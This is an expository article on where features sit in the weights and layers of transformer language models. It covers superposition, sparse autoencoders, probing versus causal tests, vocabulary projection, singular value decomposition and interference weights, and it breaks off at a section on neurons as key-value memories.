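# Where features are located in the weights and layers of transformer language models

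## What does it mean for a feature to be located in the weights?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and then stay the same for every text. For each text, the model uses its weights to compute other numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work inside, describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents and uses, such as a passage being in French or a word naming a city.

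Features are patterns in activations, so a weight matrix can hold one only indirectly, through weights that either respond to the pattern or produce it. Identifying these weights requires knowing the parts of the network and having a rule for reading its matrices.

### The matrices of a transformer

At every token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, or coordinates, and passes through 32 layers, according to the model table in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026). The embedding matrix supplies the stream's starting value, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, and each of these takes the current stream as input and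 adds its output back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token.

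Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head's query (Q) and key (K) matrices turn the stream at each position into a short query and a short key, each with 128 entries in Llama 3 8B. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, after scaling and normalisation, determines how much information moves to the first position from the second. The value (V) matrix computes that information, and the output (O) matrix maps the result back to the full width of the stream. Code usually joins the heads' matrices into one large matrix of each kind. Elhage and colleagues showed that this gives the same result as running every head separately with its own slice of O and adding up the outputs, so we can describe what a single head contributes. To save weights, each layer of Llama 3 8B has only 8 sets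 of keys and values for its 32 query heads, and four query heads share each set.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In the original design, one matrix maps the residual stream to a longer vector of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, and a second matrix maps the units back to the stream. Llama 3 uses a gated variant called SwiGLU, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This variant has three matrices, two of which, the gate and up matrices, multiply the stream. The layer applies the nonlinear function to the gate matrix's result, multiplies the output by the up matrix's result, unit by unit, and uses the down matrix to map the product back to the stream.

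Before each layer, a normalisation step also rescales the stream and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how to fold these numbers into the matrix that follows. Anyone comparing weights across coordinates should do this first, because otherwise a small weight on a strongly amplified coordinate looks unimportant.

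### Rows, columns and neurons

Throughout, a matrix W multiplies a column vector x from the left, so y = Wx. Output coordinate i is the sum, over all j, of input coordinate j times the weight in row i and column j. Column j therefore contains all the weights applied to input coordinate j, and row i contains all the weights used to compute output coordinate i.

When a transformer weight matrix takes the residual stream as input, each of its rows is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the stream. The row is a read direction: for a stream vector of fixed norm, the corresponding output entry is largest when the vector points along the row. When a matrix's output is added to the stream, each of its columns has the same number of dimensions as the stream and is a write direction.

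| Matrix | Side facing the stream | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, K, V | input | a read direction of the head | one stream coordinate |
| O | output | one stream coordinate | a write direction of the head |
| Gate, up | input | a read direction of one neuron | one stream coordinate |
| Down | output | one stream coordinate | the write direction of one neuron |
| Embedding | output | one stream coordinate | the vector of one token |
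| Unembedding | input | the read direction for one token's score | one stream coordinate |

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Neuron 7 consists of row 7 of the up matrix (u), column 7 of the down matrix (w) and, in a gated layer, row 7 of the gate matrix (g). Given the layer's input x, a gated neuron computes the number a = σ(g·x)(u·x), where σ is the nonlinear function, and adds a times w to the residual stream. An ungated neuron does the same with a = σ(u·x). *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) calls an ungated neuron a rank-one reader and writer because it responds to a single direction, u, and writes along a single direction, w.

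Papers use different conventions for rows and columns. Ferrando and colleagues write activations as row vectors and multiply from the other side, xW, so in their notation a neuron is a column of the input matrix and a row of the output matrix. The computation is the same, but rows and columns swap roles, which makes mistakes easy. Dewage and colleagues state in their method section that the rows of O correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which agrees with the table above. Later they interpret bands of large weights along the columns of O as preferred output dimensions. By their stated shapes, however, a column of O corresponds to one entry of a head's internal result, so a column band would point to particular heads. Their interpretation does not fit unless their plots show the transposed matrix.

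### Features as directions

Most work on features treats each feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation vector as approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues list exceptions to this linear picture, in which a concept seems to occupy a curved surface or several interacting subspaces instead of a line.

Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects whether the model expresses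 it.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or training singles out, so features may tend to line up with them. The hidden units of an MLP layer have one because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units would change the result. The architecture doesn't single out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some coordinates still stand out in trained models.

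Superposition has the opposite effect. A model in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. This interference decreases as features become rarer, because they are seldom active together. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

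A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that features can be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons, in which case every neuron responds to a mixture of features. This can happen even in a stream of width 4.

### A worked example in four coordinates

Suppose a model represents "this word names a city" along (1, 0, 0, 0). The feature occupies one coordinate. Another model represents the same thing along (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which has the same length but uses all four coordinates equally. The participation ratio puts a number on the difference. For a vector of length 1 it is one divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the entries:

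PR(v) = 1 / (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + v₃⁴ + v₄⁴)

The first direction has a participation ratio of 1/1 = 1. For the second, each fourth power is 1/16 and they sum to 1/4, so the participation ratio is 1/(1/4) = 4.

A neuron that should respond to the city feature has a row r in the up matrix. In the first model, its response to the feature is the row's first entry, r₁. The other three entries don't affect that response, so a row of (1, 0, 0, 0) is enough. The weights that read this feature therefore all lie in column 1 of the up matrix, and the same is true of every other matrix that takes the stream as input.

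In the second model, the response to the city feature is (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)/2. A row of (1, 0, 0, 0) still gives 1/2, so a single nonzero weight is enough to produce a response, but it isn't enough to tell features apart. Suppose the model has three more features, along (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2), (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2) and (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2). All four directions are at right angles to each other, so there is no superposition, yet the row (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the same response of 1/2 to each feature. The only rows that respond to the city feature and ignore the other three are nonzero multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1). Changing the last entry of the row (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to zero reduces its response to the city feature from 1 to 3/4 and changes its responses to the other three from 0 to 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4.

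The down matrix writes features to the stream in the same way. A neuron that adds the first model's city feature needs one non-zero entry in its column, and one that adds the second model's version needs four equal entries. Superposition appears when a model has to fit a fifth feature. If the second model puts this feature along (1, 0, 0, 0), it overlaps each of the four existing features by 1/2, and no row can respond to only one of the five when the other four vary freely.

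In a real stream, the participation ratio should be compared with that of a random direction, because even a random direction is not spread evenly across the coordinates. The fourth powers of a random unit vector's entries sum to 3/(d + 2) on average in d dimensions, which gives a participation ratio of about 1,366 for a stream of width 4,096. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) measured this sum, called the inverse participation ratio, for singular vectors of attention scores in 16 language models. Those vectors have one entry for each of L token positions, and the average was 3.17/L, close to the 3/L of random Gaussian entries.

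Papers also define the participation ratio differently. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applies the inverse participation ratio to singular vectors of weight matrices, so a vector with a single non-zero entry has the value 1. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the name "participation ratio" for the fourth root of the quantity above, which would be 1.41 instead of 4 for the spread-out city feature. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes a participation ratio from eigenvalues, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which measures how many directions a set of activations spreads across. If the activations all lay along the line (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), this ratio would be 1, while the ratio computed from the entries of that vector would be 4.

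### How researchers find the directions

The example gave the feature directions, but in a trained model nobody knows them beforehand. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an extra network trained on the activations at one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and its decoder D reconstructs h as a sum of D's columns, weighted by z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. After training, each column of D is a candidate feature direction.

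A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features. It is therefore a sparse substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE represents the activations at one point in the model.

Neither network is part of the model. An SAE feature is "at layer 12" because researchers trained the SAE on layer 12, so the label is little evidence of where the model computes the feature. The directions also depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features.

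### Decodable, written, or needed

"The feature is in layer 12" can mean that one can decode it there, that layer 12 computes or writes it, or that the model's output depends on layer 12. Papers often switch between these meanings, which is easy to do because the residual stream is additive. Suppose the embedding writes the city feature, one neuron in layer 5 reads it, and no later component reads or erases it. What a component adds to the stream stays there until another component cancels it, so the feature is decodable at layers 5, 12 and 30, even though only the embedding wrote it. Deleting it from the stream just before layer 5's MLP may change the output, but deleting it at layer 12 will not.

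To test decodability, researchers train a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict the property from the activations. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain the information, but a flexible enough probe can learn to predict almost anything. One standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so one can take the dot product of each output with a feature's direction and look for large contributions to help identify which components wrote the feature. A component that writes a feature did not necessarily compute it. For example, an attention head may only move a feature that an MLP computed earlier at another position.

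Testing whether a model's answer depends on a component requires intervening on that component. Ablation sets the component's output to zero or to its average and measures how the answer changes. A related method, activation patching, replaces the component's activations with those from a different text. A large change is good evidence that the answer depends on the component, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another component may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

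Experiments show that a feature can be easy to decode in one layer but affect the output from another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the objects' positions, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also found a gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses, both in models of balanced brackets, where the relevant variables can be calculated exactly, and with templated English sentences.

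*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) identified the SAE features in language models that lay closest to the direction of a truthfulness probe. Those features were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Adding statistics on when each feature is active recovered substantially more of the causal features, but intervention was still needed to distinguish them from features that were useful only to the probe. Under the definition of Barez and colleagues, a direction must pass more than the probe test to count as a feature.

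## Can features be read directly from weight matrices?

Probes and sparse autoencoders find features in activations, so their results depend on the texts researchers ran through the model. A feature read from the fixed weights would also hold for inputs outside any test set. Finding it could take a few matrix multiplications instead of a pass over millions of tokens.

A row of the up matrix in Llama 3 8B is hard to read directly because it is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers. Interpreting it requires comparing it with other vectors in the same space. Researchers have used token vectors, the directions that a matrix amplifies most, and the read and write directions of the model's other components.

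### Comparing weights with tokens

The unembedding matrix U turns the final residual stream into token scores (logits). A neuron's write direction w has as many dimensions as the stream, so one can multiply it by U too. The result, Uw, has one number per token, which is how much the neuron raises that token's score per unit of activation, ignoring later layers and the final normalisation. The tokens with the highest numbers are the ones the neuron promotes most. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of a feature with high scores for "Food" and "food", which suggests that it represents food. Researchers call this method vocabulary projection, or the logit lens when they apply it to activations.

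Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this method to every kind of matrix in GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million parameters. For a read direction, they took the dot product with each token's embedding to find which token vectors would activate the component most. For an attention head, they multiplied the combined query and key matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides. This gives a table of how strongly a query from each token matches a key from every other token. A similar table for the value and output matrices shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another. In some heads the largest entries paired words by gender or geography, and in others they joined parts of words.

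Such examples are weak evidence about the model as a whole, because Dar and colleagues picked the heads by hand and drew their MLP examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose read and write directions share at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. Their comparison of separately trained models is more convincing. They trained two BERT models from different random starting weights and matched the layers of one to the layers of the other by the similarity of their weights. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number when the weights were first projected onto the vocabulary, but the matching looked random without projection. They also passed activations from GPT-2 medium through the vocabulary into the last layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In 3 of 11 attempts the combined model reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so the vocabulary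 carried some information from one model to the other, though unreliably.

The training process offers one reason why token lists should make sense at all. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what the weights of an attention-only transformer look like early in training. Their model has one coordinate per token, so its matrices are already tables of token pairs. After s steps with learning rate η, starting from weights near zero, the output matrix is approximately sη times a table with the entries

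P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/V

where P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j|i) is how often token j follows it, and V is the size of the vocabulary. An entry is positive when j follows i more often than it would if all tokens were equally likely. The value and attention matrices combine this table with another that records which tokens occur earlier in the same passage.

In a three-layer model trained on simple stories, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes over the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity fell but was still above 0.7 when the loss had dropped from 8.00 to 5.35. Im and colleagues also compared the prediction with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Agreement was strong at the start and then declined, first in the earlier layers. The weights therefore seem to reflect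 token statistics at first, and further training adds information that a table of token pairs doesn't contain.

The main limitation that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* identifies is that vocabulary projection assumes the model's middle layers use the same directions as its output. A neuron in an early layer may respond to a feature that later layers transform before it affects any token. Sorting the tokens still produces a top ten for that neuron, and a reader can't tell from the list alone that it is meaningless.

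In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) chose kurtosis to separate meaningful lists from meaningless ones. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the token scores after rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. It is high when a direction affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. For scores that average zero, it equals the vocabulary size divided by their participation ratio. They checked this measure on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that other researchers had already found to promote a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

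Most neurons have low kurtosis, perhaps because they mix several concepts. ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy and colleagues, is designed to separate them. It searches for a direction with higher kurtosis that still points roughly the same way as the neuron's weight vector, masks the tokens responsible for the high value, and searches again, 50 times in all. To test the directions, the team had a language model describe each one and then write 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the fitting texts. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 71% and 58% of directions passed, and in two layers of Gemma-2-2B, 46% and 47%. The chance rate was between 17% and 25%. SAE features matched to the same neurons passed 33% to 49% of the time. A simpler baseline, which repeatedly takes and masks the top tokens of the unmodified vector,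 did no better than chance in Gemma.

That last result means that, with plain vocabulary projection, a typical neuron's top tokens give little information about what activates it. ROTATE does better, but its scores don't come from the weights alone. Its search uses no text, but the language model that wrote the descriptions received both the top tokens and passages in which the direction was strongly present. The team also chose layers where they expected weights to align well with the vocabulary.

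### Splitting a matrix into singular directions

Vocabulary projection interprets a direction, but someone has to choose the direction first. Singular value decomposition (SVD) derives a set of them from the matrix itself. It writes any matrix W as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term takes the dot product of the input with v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs u scaled by the result. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The first term has the largest singular value, so v₁ is the input direction that the matrix amplifies most. The number of terms, r, is the matrix's rank.

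For an attention head, researchers usually decompose the product of two matrices, either query and key or value and output, because many different pairs of query and key matrices give the same attention scores. The product has at most as many terms as the head has dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-2. The method also works on the unembedding matrix. Using only that matrix and the tokenizer, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists the tokens whose scores rise most when the final residual stream points along each of the matrix's leading directions.

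In 2022, researchers at the company Conjecture projected singular vectors of GPT-2 weight matrices onto the vocabulary. In GPT-2 medium they labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the MLP up matrix of each layer, and accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. They accepted most of the leading directions in the later layers. One attention head had separate directions for fire, water and animals, among others. They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. The accepted share often rose from about 40 or 50% in early layers to 80 or 90% in late ones. These percentages are probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to assign themes to unrelated words and a second prompt to check its answers only partly corrected this. Random matrices produced no themes.

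The same researchers deleted the fire direction from its head by subtracting σuvᵀ. In a prompt that called for the word "fire", this lowered the word's log-probability much more than deleting other directions did. The direction therefore had the expected effect, although deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior. The researchers had much less success with query and key matrices. In many matrices, the direction with the largest singular value corresponded only to the most common tokens.

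### When singular vectors match features

A meaningful token list doesn't explain why a feature should align with a singular vector. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a small model whose features they could observe directly. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and an attention head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the head's query-key matrix had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector pointed along the query feature, and the right singular vector along the key feature. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the strongest pairs corresponded to the largest singular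 values.

Their first theorem gives a condition for this. Let Σ be the sum of xxᵀ over all features x that can occur in the query token. If the head should detect only x₁ in that token, the left singular vector of the trained matrix points along Σ⁻¹x₁. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of x₁ in crowded directions, where other features would trigger the detector by mistake. If the features are spread equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along x₁. The same holds for the key token. With more features than dimensions, no matrix can detect x₁ and ignore every other feature, so the proof uses a target that already has the form Σ⁻¹x₁ and shows that training recovers it.

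Features in real models are not spread equally. A second theorem covers small deviations from equal spread, but when the query and key features deviate equally, its bound is informative only for deviations below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured the deviation in GPT-2, using SAE features as stand-ins for the true ones, and found values between 10 and 55, which are too large for the bound to be informative. In simulations, they stretched the toy model's features along a random direction until the deviation reached 50, and the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. However, real features could be uneven in more complicated ways.

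They tested a consequence of alignment in real models. A head's attention score is the sum over k of (q·uₖ)σₖ(vₖ·s), where q and s are the stream vectors at the query and key positions. If singular vectors match features, and only a few features matter for a given pair of tokens, a few terms should account for most of the score. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and examined heads that earlier work had found to be involved in this task. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the amount by which the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. Because some terms are negative, this count can be small even when many terms contribute, so a control matters more than the count. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the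 score was no longer concentrated in a few terms. This concentration was also absent at the start of training.

The terms that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values. A singular value measures how much a matrix amplifies an input pointing in a particular direction, but it doesn't measure how strongly real inputs point that way.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested how important singular directions are by intervening on them. They gave each direction in every head and MLP layer a weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. They substituted activations from a slightly altered prompt for the part of a direction that a weight removed. A small set of directions reproduced the model's behaviour closely. Even heads that researchers had described as doing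 one job used several directions for different parts of it.

### Where singular directions fail

Singular vectors are at right angles, and features in superposition are not. Take three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose a matrix reads each feature and writes it back along the same direction, so that W = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ. This sum is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so its two singular values are equal and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid singular vectors. The decomposition therefore gives two arbitrary axes, at most one of which can match any of the three features.

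Singular vectors are also unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has its singular vectors along the coordinate axes, but changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates these vectors by about 32 degrees. In a trained matrix with many similar singular values, a little noise is enough to mix the corresponding directions, and only the subspace they span is stable. A poor token list for one of these directions is therefore not evidence that the subspace lacks features.

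Rank is another limit, because a head with 64 internal dimensions has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors, however many features it uses. Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional toy head up to ten feature pairs to detect. The strongest pairs each had their own singular direction, while the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value. If large models behave the same way, the leading directions would be the most reliable and the last ones would be mixtures of features. Some newer methods learn rank-one components that need not be at right angles to each other.

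### Virtual weights

SVD is applied to one matrix at a time. Virtual weights measure how strongly one feature directly affects another. In the simplest case, an earlier component writes a feature along direction w, a later component reads along direction r, and the virtual weight between them is the dot product r·w. If a matrix M lies on the path, such as an attention head's combined value and output matrices, the virtual weight is r·(Mw). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines the term this way. A neuron's token list consists of the virtual weights from the neuron to every token's score.

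Suppose a component should respond only to f₁, one of the three features at 120 degrees, and reads along r = f₁. Its virtual weight is 1 from f₁ and −1/2 from each of f₂ and f₃. When f₁ and f₂ are both active at full strength, the component receives 1/2 instead of 1, and when all three are, it receives 0. No other read direction solves the problem. The three vectors sum to zero, so any r at right angles to both f₂ and f₃ is also at right angles to f₁.

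If each of three components is meant to read one feature, there are nine virtual weights between features and components. Three are intended, and the other six are nonzero because three directions have to fit into two dimensions. If only f₂ is active, the component for f₁ receives −1/2, and a ReLU sets this negative value to zero. The importance of a virtual weight depends on both its size and how often the features are active at the same time.

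Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unintended connections interference weights and consider two ways of defining them. One compares each virtual weight with its value in an ideal model that has enough dimensions to avoid superposition. The other checks whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. They trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts, and found that the intended weights were similar in both runs but the interference weights were unrelated. The two kinds could mostly be told apart by size in this model, but their sizes overlapped in a second toy model, which had to compute a more complicated function of 128 features in 16 dimensions. They point to the same overlap in an earlier language model, for a feature that responds to text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits.

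*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a learned method to rank the virtual weights in a 128-feature model of this kind and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The pruned model reached a lower loss than the full one, so some of the removed weights had been raising the loss. Overlap between features isn't always harmful noise, though. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a model can place them so that each one's overlap helps reconstruct the other.

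### Interference in a trained language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured the effect of virtual weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of width 256, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices between the nonlinear steps. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP layer, and a correction for its errors keeps the model's output exactly the same.

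The original model has 2.9 million parameters. Writing out each connection separately gives about 331 million virtual weights. There are 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), which explains the counts below.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to token score, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to transcoder feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
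| Transcoder feature to token score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to token score, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to transcoder feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Query input to key input | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The expansion adds no information, since all 331 million numbers are computed from the parameters of the model and the transcoder. Training can't adjust one of them without changing others.

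The team measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. More exactly, it estimates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to the score of token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

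where s is the activity of the weight's source, pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j, and E is the average over text. Size enters as w², but the other factors can outweigh it. Suppose one weight leads to a token with probability 0.2 and another, twice as large, leads to a token with probability 0.0001. With equally active sources, the larger weight is about 400 times less effective.

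Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when a weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative values. It is a more direct measure than effectiveness but takes a lot of compute to estimate, because a weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and a stable average requires a large amount of text. The team estimated effectiveness for every weight on about 537 million tokens. Outside a few worked examples, they measured helpfulness only on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

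### A large weight that only does harm

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, predicting "E" after the token "IN". "E" gets the highest overall score because three paths through the model all score it fairly high, though none ranks it first. The direct path from the current token and its position ranks "Mrs" first, attention ranks "ely" first, and the MLP layer ranks "ATION" first.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any token's score leads to "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the weight has an effect, it takes probability away from the correct answer. The effect is tiny because the other paths push "utions" down, and the weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" was no longer at the top.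 "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case endings. A vocabulary projection of the vector for "IN" would put "utions" at the top.

In other cases the largest weights are helpful, as with a transcoder feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective and harmful. A reader could not have told from the sizes of the weights which of these two lists to trust.

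A feature that responds to line breaks in code shows another way to misread the weights. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position has little net effect because attention adds nearly the opposite amount for each one. The direct weight from the line-break token is small, and those from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Attention detects that the surrounding text is code and would activate the feature on any whitespace token, but the negative weights suppress it on all of them except line breaks. One can see this only by considering the direct and attention paths together.

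### How much of the model is interference?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on text the model had not seen. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token, and uniform guessing would give 8.32. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss far more. In a sample from across the range of effectiveness, the least effective weights barely affected the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful, which is why the method works. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

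The remaining model is still not small. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Not all of these matter much, so the team also estimated how many weights are needed to preserve most of the total helpfulness. Preserving 90% of it takes about 2.4% of the weights, or roughly 8 million, and preserving 99% takes 13.6%, or roughly 45 million. Both counts exceed the original's 2.9 million parameters. The estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

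Turner and colleagues suspect that a better ranking wouldn't make the model much sparser, and that the problem is describing it in terms of tokens and transcoder features. For example, if the model treats all French word endings alike, thousands of virtual weights might express a single rule. Describing the same computation in terms of other directions could make it look simpler.

Size alone ranks these weights poorly, so a large virtual weight is only a hypothesis about what the model does. Testing it requires data on how often the source is active, whether the target is a plausible outcome then, and what the other paths contribute. The same caution applies to the top tokens in a list and the largest singular values, which are also ranked by size. Weights alone can still show which direct connections are possible. If a virtual weight is zero, the source has no direct effect on the target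 in any text.

A one-layer model can't show how far this applies to large models. It has no features in one layer that feed features in another, so the study couldn't measure interference between layers or how errors might build up over dozens of them. Most large models also normalise the stream before each layer, which makes the strength of a connection depend on the text. The share of harmful weights may change with width. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/16 in a stream of width 256 and by about 1/64 in one of width 4,096, so individual interference weights may be smaller in a wider model, though there are many more of them. The small model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

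The measurements would be hard to repeat on a large model, mainly because ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, so those weights had no effect on that text. The researchers did not measure whether the connections that were in use helped or harmed the predictions.

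## Do features line up with single neurons?

Neurons are already part of the model, and each has its own read and write directions. Researchers can therefore look for features in them without first computing singular vectors or training a transcoder. If every feature had its own neuron, finding a feature's weights would only require looking up that neuron.

### Why neurons have preferred axes

Suppose an MLP layer has two hidden units and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the up matrix gives the units the values (1, −1), the ReLU returns (1, 0). We can rotate the units by 45 degrees by multiplying the up matrix by a rotation and the down matrix by the opposite rotation. Without the ReLU, the two rotations would cancel. With it, the rotated units have the values (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the opposite rotation turns them back into (1, −1) instead of (1,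 0), so the layer's output changes.

A network therefore can't replace its neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them, and the loss depends on which features share a neuron. Having its own neuron helps a feature because the nonlinear function can remove weak interference from other features before it reaches the rest of the model.

The output of the MLP layer has no such axes, because no function acts on the residual stream's coordinates one at a time. In a model like Llama 3, one could fold the learned scales of the normalisation steps into the matrices, then rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the predictions. Each output coordinate is also a sum over all the layer's neurons, of which there are 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B.

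Preferred axes make it possible for features to line up with neurons, but don't guarantee it. If a model has more features than neurons, some features have to share neurons. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to exactly one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

### Memories, knowledge neurons and sparse probes

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as key-value memories. A neuron's read direction is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its write direction is a value that changes the scores of possible next tokens when the key matches. In this account, a key may match more than one pattern.

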